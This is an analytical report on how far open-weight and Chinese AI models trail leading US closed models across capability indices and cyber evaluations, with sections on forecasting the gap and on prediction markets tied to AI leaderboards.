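On the Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3 scored between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, which were released 49 and 37 days before it. On a preliminary ECI calculated by scaling01, it scored 155.5, between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, which put its lag at 4.4 to 5.3 months. Trend lines gave longer lags of 2.9 months on the Artificial Analysis index and 6.1 months on the ECI.

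scaling01's calculations help show how much the indices' different scales matter. Artificial Analysis scores cannot go above 100, so scaling01 converted them to log-odds and fitted a line that predicts a model's ECI from its Artificial Analysis score. The line predicted an ECI of 158.3 for Kimi K3, with an 80% interval from 154.5 to 162.0. Kimi K3's preliminary ECI was almost 3 points lower than predicted, and its ECI in Epoch AI's September data, 157.3, was 1 point lower. At 14 ECI points a year, a shortfall of 1 to 3 points equals roughly one to two and a half months.

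Kimi K3 therefore seems to do somewhat better on the tests that Artificial Analysis uses, where agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the weight. The shortfall could be chance, since it is well within the prediction's interval. It also does not explain the whole difference. GPT-5.5 came out in April and scored 158.7, so even with the predicted score of 158.3, Kimi K3 would have been at least two and a half months behind on the ECI.

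A third index, Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, compares models over time on one scale and gives a lag that falls between the lags from the other two. Raschka used it to estimate that Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on the day its weights came out. Moonshot had promised the weights by 27 July, 11 days after the launch. If it released them that day, the lag at launch was 84 days, or almost three months.

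#### The joint cyber assessment

The gap in cyber skills was larger. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, while the strongest American models averaged 76%. UK AISI and CAISI based Kimi K3's overall cyber rating on this test alone because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited what they could run. They rated all the other models on more tasks from more areas of cybersecurity.

Kimi K3's rating has a wider confidence interval than the others because the test has only 41 tasks, all about developing exploits. The interval does not account for the possibility that Kimi K3 is much better or worse at exploits than at other cyber tasks. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) called the 32.2% an "overall score", which readers could easily mistake for a measure of all cyber skills.

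The models ranked in the same order in a second comparison, "The Last Ones". On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 step 17 and the strongest American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole exercise in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven of ten.

CAISI's earlier results give a minimum for Kimi K3's lag. GPT-5.5, released in April, scored 41% on ExploitBench in those results. Kimi K3 had not reached that level by mid-July, so it was more than two and a half months behind. However, scores from different reports may not be fully comparable. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's July report and 24% in the joint assessment. If both scores have the standard error of 0.9 points that CAISI gave for the first, the difference between them is about twice its own standard error. It could be due to chance or a change in the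 set-up, and neither report explains it.

### The day of measurement

In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used a version of the ECI built from cyber tests. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had the highest score of the open-weight models at 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest score overall at 171. Mantell and Stewart caution that some scores come from only a few tests.

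Epoch AI measured the lag of six to seven months up to mid-October, when it published the estimate. CAISI had published an assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, so the model was already at least a month old by then, and its lag on release was at most five to six months. AISI measures from release to release, so its range of four to seven months differs little from Epoch AI's estimate.

Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) likened the model's ability to build exploits to that of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April. Anthropic sells competing models, so its view needs independent support. On Epoch AI's cyber index, Mythos Preview still scored 165, 5 points above GLM-5.3.

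The measurement date matters even more for Kimi K3.1 Pro, because its lag is shorter. The model scored 337 on the Progress Index, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September. Moonshot offered the model through its own service from 23 October and released the weights on 4 November. The lag grew from 52 days on the first date to 64 on the second and 93 on 3 December, when Raschka wrote, although no score changed in that time.

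The same model was further behind on cyber ranges. AISI found it comparable to Claude Mythos 5, from June, on three new ranges, though neither model completed the hardest range. The lag was about four months when Moonshot launched the model and five when it released the weights, more than twice the lag on the Progress Index. Since the model and the release dates are the same, the difference must come mainly from what the tests measure.

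A gap in points can also change quickly. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that the model scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's main index on its launch day, 3 points behind Claude Opus 5.5. By 4 December the gap was 11 to 12 points, according to *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026).

New American models account for at least part of this increase, and changes to the index may account for some of it too. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives the score of 55 on version 4.3.2, which has ten tests, while version 5.0.1 has nine tests and different weights. If the December figure comes from the newer version, the two gaps are not on the same scale.

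### Chinese models and open-weight models

Most estimates of the open-weight lag in 2026 are also estimates of a Chinese lag, because the best open-weight models were Chinese. The two lags can still differ, because the best Chinese model is sometimes closed. In Epoch AI's original scores, the best Chinese model at the end of 2025 was Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, which was closed. Kimi K3.1 Pro was also closed for its first 12 days, during which it narrowed the gap between China and the United States but not the gap between open-weight and closed models.

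Amazon's release of Ergo on 1 December makes it possible to separate country from openness. These are Raschka's figures for 3 December:

| Group | Best model | Progress Index | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, closed | Claude Fable 5.2 | 368 | none |
| China, open-weight | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 337 | 93 days |
| US, open-weight | Ergo | 323 | 177 days |

Ergo, the American open-weight model, was almost twice as far behind as the Chinese one. Other American developers had reached Ergo's level in June, so the 177 days measure how long American companies took to release an open-weight model of that quality and are little evidence of how far American developers can get. The 14-point difference between Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo is more useful to policymakers who want to know how much users of open-weight models depend on China.

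Raschka puts the two open-weight leaders about three months apart, which is the difference between their lags behind closed models. This measures how long closed models took to get from Ergo's level to Kimi K3.1 Pro's, not how long American open-weight developers took to catch up with Chinese ones. That direct lag could be as short as 27 days, the time between the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights and Amazon's release of Ergo's. Closed models passed the earlier Kimi K3's level in April and Ergo's only in June, so Kimi K3 had not reached Ergo's score. The direct lag would be longer if another Chinese model, such as GLM-5.3, had passed Ergo's level before November.

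### Whether the gap is closing

Evaluators disagree about whether the gap is growing or shrinking, as well as about its size. AISI estimated the cyber gap at six to ten months through most of 2025 and four to seven months in July 2026, and in December it said that the gap had "broadly held". On the Artificial Analysis index, the lag fell from almost ten months in December 2024 to two to three and a half months in the first half of 2026. Epoch AI's average for open-weight models rose from about three months in its 2025 analysis to four in 2026, though its rule for deciding when a model has caught up may have changed. In the WeirdML team's comparison, the gap was smallest around January 2025 and has grown since.

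The starting point explains some of this. The peak on the Artificial Analysis index is DeepSeek-V3, and the WeirdML team's low point is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released less than a month later. A trend that starts with DeepSeek-V3 is much more likely to fall than one that starts with R1. The peak may also be exaggerated. *How far behind is open-source AI?* notes that the index uses today's hard tests for every date, so early models score low and their order is noisy. A small error in DeepSeek-V3's score could have shifted the date it was matched to by months.

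Results conflict on whether the gap has shrunk since R1. On the Progress Index, the lag on the day a model's weights were released fell from 130 days for R1 to 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The WeirdML team found growing lags on both public and private tests, so the conflict is not explained by whether tests are kept private. Open-weight developers may have improved fastest at the agent and coding tasks that Artificial Analysis favours, but nobody has tested this by measuring the same models on both sets of benchmarks. It is therefore unclear whether the general gap shrank or grew between early 2025 and late 2026.

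### The leading American developers

The order of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind depended on the week and the index. On 23 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were tied on the ECI, while Anthropic was 5 points ahead on the Artificial Analysis index:

| Developer | Best ECI score | Best Artificial Analysis score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 169 (Claude Opus 5.5) | 58 (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| OpenAI | 169 (GPT-6 Astra) | 53 (GPT-6 Astra) |
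| Google DeepMind | 166 (Gemini 4 Argon) | 53 (Gemini 4 Argon) |

The ECI scores come from Mantell and Stewart and the others from Willison.

Five days later, Google's restricted Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the Artificial Analysis index, and Anthropic regained it in November with Claude Fable 5.2. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record ECI score of 174 for Fable 5.2 on 11 November, which ended the tie after 19 days.

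Even on a single day, the scores were too close to support a firm order. Suppose each ECI score in the table has a 90% interval of 2.5 points either way, as GPT-5.5's roughly did, and the errors are independent. Anthropic and OpenAI would then be equally likely to have the better model, and Google would have about an 86% chance of being third, a 12% chance of being second and a 2% chance of being first. Fable 5.2's 5-point lead over the October leaders is harder to attribute to chance, because it is more than two standard errors. But OpenAI soon had a newer model too, GPT-6.2 Astra, and Fable 5.2 was only 3 points ahead of it on Anthropic's own version of the index.

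A gap of 3 points also represented less time than it would have a year earlier, because the frontier had sped up. It rose from about 162 points at the end of June to 174 by 11 November, or roughly 30 points a year. At that rate, 3 points take five weeks, compared with more than two and a half months at the earlier rate of 14 points a year. The lag was similar for Gemini 4 Argon, which tied with Claude Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September. Google gave partners access to Argon about four weeks later, on 30 September, and released it to the public after about six weeks, on 13 October.

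Developers' rates of progress are no more stable than their ranks. In July, scaling01 fitted a trend line for each company and found that Anthropic was gaining 25 ECI points a year and OpenAI 14.3. Anthropic's line included Mythos Preview, which had no official ECI score, so scaling01 used an estimate of 161, with a 90% interval from 158 to 166. Without that model, Anthropic's rate fell to 18.1 points a year.

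Individual tests produce different rankings again. Epoch AI had models play the strategy video game Slay the Spire. At the hardest difficulty, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol won 20% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra won 17%, while the other models tested won almost none. When Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra roughly tied.

xAI is harder to place. In March it was second on Arena, 8 points behind Anthropic. None of the five models that Mantell and Stewart listed at the top of the ECI in October was xAI's, and scaling01's company trends leave it out. A rank from votes in March is poor evidence of its capability in December.

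The gap between the American leaders and their followers was clearer on most of these measures. Kimi K3 scored 157.3 in the September data, about 12 ECI points below the October leaders, or more than five standard errors under the same assumptions. These scores come from two versions of the index, but revisions of a point or two would not close the gap. When Epoch AI tested models on its own work, open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks.

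The Artificial Analysis index is the exception. On 23 October, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 2 points higher on it than Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. A Chinese company therefore ranked second that day, ahead of OpenAI and Google. But on the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis also produces, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored no higher than Fable 5.1. The two indices combine their tests differently, but the published scores do not show which tests account for the difference.

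## Using a measured gap in a forecast

The simplest forecast adds the current lag to the leading model's release date. Raschka measured lags of 130, 95 and 64 days for DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro on the days their weights came out. Claude Fable 5.2, the best closed model on the Progress Index on 3 December 2026, came out in early November. If the next lag is in the same range, an open-weight model will match Fable 5.2 between mid-January and mid-March 2027.

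### Constant lags, trends and causes

That forecast holds the time lag constant, so it assumes that the follower will speed up whenever the leader does. A six-month lag is 7 ECI points when the frontier rises by 14 points a year, but 15 points when it rises by 30. If the follower instead stayed 7 points behind at the faster pace, the lag would shrink to less than three months. A forecaster therefore has to decide whether the lag or the points gap is more likely to stay the same.

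A constant lag is a reasonable default assumption for open-weight models, since Epoch AI put the average lag at three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The assumption fails if the follower loses something it depended on, such as chips or access to the leader's outputs. It also fails if the best follower stops publishing its weights, which would lengthen the open-weight lag without making anyone's models worse.

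Extrapolating a shrinking lag assumes that whatever has been shrinking it will continue at the same rate. This is least plausible when the lag is nearly zero, because a follower saves time by copying methods that already work, and one that has nearly caught up has little left to copy.

The third approach is to model the causes of the gap. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) treats the gap mainly as a question of money. It predicts that Chinese open-weight developers will run into funding difficulties first, possibly by late 2026, and that the effect on capability will show three to nine months later. It also expects closed developers to benefit from the data they collect when people use their coding agents at work.

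Causal forecasts can predict a change that past trends don't show, but they require estimates of each effect's size as well as its direction. Interconnects called it surprising that closed models had not pulled further ahead by mid-2026, given their advantage in computing power. A forecast based on computing power alone would also have overestimated their lead.

Even a correct causal forecast can take a long time to confirm. Suppose a follower is 8 ECI points behind, both sides gain 14 points a year, and a funding shortage then slows the follower to 10 points a year. After three months the gap has grown by only 1 point, which is within the error of the scores. After a year the gap is 12 points, and the lag has grown from about seven months to about ten.

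### The forecast for 3 December 2026

In June 2026, Dborin fitted a straight line to the lag of open-weight models on the Artificial Analysis index (*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*). The lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and the line reached zero around 3 December 2026. Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, did not take the date very seriously.

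Dborin then repeated the calculation on 18 separate benchmarks from Artificial Analysis. The average lag was almost flat, at just under five months. On the coding index, open-weight models had gone from 15 months behind to one or two months behind, while the lag on most other tests had grown moderately. So the prediction in the title depended heavily on coding.

It also rested on few data points. By June, *How far behind is open-source AI?* had counted only 23 open-weight models that set a record on this index, and some of them did so before the trend began.

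With so few releases, one model can move the forecast by months. DeepSeek-V3 lagged by 9.8 months in December 2024, and DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged by 2.2 months in April 2026. A line through those two points reaches zero in September 2026. Replacing V4 Pro with GLM-5.2, which lagged by 3.4 months in June, moves the date to March 2027. Dborin's fit used more points, but the latest releases still strongly influenced where the line ended.

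On 3 December, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind. Amazon had released the weights of Ergo two days earlier, so a major open-weight model did arrive that week, but Ergo was 175 days behind. These are the lags that other forecasts available in June would have given:

| Method | Forecast lag | Error against 93 days |
|---|---|---|
| Dborin's trend line | 0 months | 3 months too short |
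| GLM-5.2's lag, held constant | 3.4 months | 0.3 months too long |
| Epoch AI's average, held constant | 4 months | 1 month too long |
| Dborin's 18 benchmarks, held constant | almost 5 months | almost 2 months too long |
| Private tests in *How far behind are open models?*, held constant | 8–10 months | 5–7 months too long |

The comparison is rough because the 93 days come from the Progress Index and the forecasts come from other tests. The last row may be a good forecast for private tests. But Kimi K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind on Artificial Analysis's main index that week, so Dborin's line was wrong on its own index too.

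That index had changed in the meantime. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* records version 4.2 on 4 September and, three days later, version 4.3, which replaced one test and upgraded another. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists 14 retired evaluations. A forecast of a lag on such an index therefore also depends on which tests the index will contain.

### Three different probabilities

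Forecasts about leading models often mix up three probabilities. In an invented example, model A is rated 28 points above model B on a site like Arena, and each rating has a standard error of 12 points:

| Question | Probability | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
| Will A beat B in one vote? | 54% | The rating difference, for the same mix of prompts and voters |
| Is A truly rated above B? | 95% | The rating difference and its standard error |
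| Will A's developer be first in three months? | 40% | All developers' release plans and rates of progress, and the ranking's rules |

A lead of 28 points gives model A odds of 1.17 to 1, or a 54% chance, of winning a vote. The standard error of the difference is 12 × √2, or 17 points. The lead is 1.65 times that, so there is a 95% chance that A is really ahead, assuming neither model was favoured before the votes came in.

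The 40% depends on assumptions about the future. Suppose a rival has a 75% chance of passing A within three months, and A's developer regains first place by the deadline in a fifth of those cases. The probability that A's developer is in first place at the deadline is then 25% + 0.2 × 75% = 40%.

If both models collected four times as many votes and the lead stayed at 28 points, the 95% would rise above 99.9%, the 54% would not change, and the 40% would hardly change. At a 40% chance, a contract that pays $1 if A's developer is first in three months is worth about 40 cents. Someone who paid 90 cents for it because A is almost certainly the best model today would have paid more than twice its value.

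### Markets that depend on a leaderboard

People trade contracts like that on Polymarket and Kalshi. Each contract pays $1 if an event happens, so a price of 40 cents implies a probability of about 40%. Many of the contracts on AI depend on who is first on Arena at a particular hour.

#### Release dates and inside information

On 27 September 2026, Polymarket's price implied an 8% chance that Google would have the best model at the end of October (Humphries, 2026, *Best AI Model Odds*). By 13 October, the implied chance was 70% (吳, 2026, *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場*). Google had released Gemini 4 Argon between those dates. The model took first place on Arena's text ranking with 1,525 points, 16 more than Claude Opus 5.5 (杨, 2026, *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三*).

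A 16-point lead means winning about 52% of votes, so a tiny advantage in quality produced a very large change in the price. Most customers could not use the model yet, as Google was still rolling it out to selected users (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026).

Some people could have predicted this. 字母榜's *谷歌推出了个“做题家* (2026) reports that Argon had been on Arena since 15 September under the name "3.8 Flash". Voters could judge its answers, but only insiders knew it was Google's next flagship and when it would be released.

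Kalshi's rules for a market on coding models, reproduced in Solflare's *Which AI company will have the best coding model*, ban anyone with important non-public information from trading. Such bans are hard to enforce. In June, US authorities charged a Google employee with insider trading after the employee won more than $1 million on Polymarket (Hively, 2026, *FBI Claims Google Employee Won Over $1M On Polymarket Bets*). That case concerned Google's search data, but unannounced release dates would be just as valuable in a market on AI models.

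#### Ties and changes to the rules

The treatment of ties can decide who gets paid. Suppose Google and xAI share first place on Arena. Both have a displayed score of 1,510, xAI is slightly ahead before rounding, and Google's model has more votes. Four sets of rules would give four different results:

| Contract | Rule for ties | Who wins |
|---|---|---|
| Kalshi's *TOPMODEL* | Higher score, then more votes, then earlier release | Google, if Kalshi uses displayed scores |
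| Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* | Higher unrounded score, then alphabetical order | xAI |
| Kalshi's *TOPAI* | A tie does not count | Neither |
| Accrue's *Which companies will have a #1 AI model this year?* | A tie is enough | Both |

Ties are common when a ranking takes the margin of error into account. In mid-November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon were 4 points apart and shared first place, according to 金融界's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). Read literally, the *TOPAI* rules would not have paid out on Google that week because its best model was tied, even though the tie was with another Google model.

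Rules also change from one market to the next. Under Accrue's rules for a market that closed on 17 April 2026, the winner was the model with the highest Arena score. The rules for Accrue's *Best AI model on May 8?* used rank instead, with score only as a tiebreaker. This change should rarely affect the winner, because the model with the highest score is always first or tied for first.

Style control matters more, because it could have given two Polymarket markets on the best model at the end of June 2026 different winners on the same day. *Which company has best AI model end of June?* used the ranking with style control off, and *Which company has top AI model end of June?* used the ranking with it on.

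The zero point of Arena's rating scale is arbitrary, so Arena could settle Polymarket's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?* by adding a constant to every rating.

#### Gaming and missing names

A contract that depends on a single moment also rewards short-lived manipulation. A few hundred false votes can change a model's rank, and they would only have to go unnoticed until the contract expires. Kalshi ignores later revisions to the leaderboard, so the result would stand even if Arena removed the votes the next day. A developer can also improve its chances legally by testing many private variants or releasing a model a week earlier.

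Market prices can be wrong about simpler things too. Kalshi's coding market depends on LiveBench, a test whose questions are regularly rewritten so that models cannot just memorise answers. 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026) reported that in August Anthropic's price was close to 60 cents, while the median forecast of an eight-member panel was 35%. The panel also gave a 9.5% chance that a company without a contract would win, in which case all nine contracts would pay nothing. This was a real possibility, since Abacus.AI, which had no contract, was fifth with a modified version of Kimi K3, 3.5 points behind the leader.

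### Whether a Chinese developer takes first place

State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* predicts that a Chinese developer will take first place on a major leaderboard, such as Arena or the Artificial Analysis index, and calls this "a matter of release timing". For example, when Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, only Claude Opus 5.5, from late September, ranked above it on the Artificial Analysis index. If Moonshot had released the same model a month earlier, a Chinese company would have been first.

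That would have been weak evidence that China had caught up. In mid-November the same model ranked only 12th for front-end coding on Arena, and no Chinese model ranked higher. State of AI tries to exclude flukes by requiring a lead that survives routine updates and affects how practitioners see the field, but the second condition is too vague to settle a bet.

The forecast also depends on whether the question is about one date or any date before a deadline. Suppose a Chinese developer has a 5% chance each month of taking first place for ten days. The chance that this happens at least once in a year is 46%, but the chance that a Chinese developer is first on a given day is less than 2%.

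### Writing a question about capability

A better question names a test that developers have not seen, a date and a margin large enough that chance is unlikely to decide the answer. Here is one for PortBench, CAISI's private programming test:

> Among models available on 30 June 2027, will the best open-weight model score within 10 percentage points of the best public closed model on PortBench? The question is void unless CAISI tests at least the top three models of each kind by ECI score, with the same harness and token budget, and publishes the results by 30 September 2027.

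Testing three models of each kind makes it less likely that CAISI will miss the real leader. Voiding the question if there are no results stops a delay at CAISI from counting as a "no". If each score has a standard error of 3 points, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 4.2 points. A true gap of 20 points would then appear as 10 or less in under 1% of tests, but a true gap close to 10 could appear as more or less than 10.

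The answer still depends partly on when closed developers release their models. A question with a fixed threshold avoids this, such as whether any open-weight model will score at least 78% on PortBench, GPT-5.5's score, by the end of February 2027. GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, so if the lag is a constant 8 to 10 months, as on other private tests, an open-weight model will reach 78% between December 2026 and February 2027. The best open-weight score in CAISI's reports up to July was DeepSeek V4 Pro's 44%, which is a reason to put the probability lower than the constant lag suggests.
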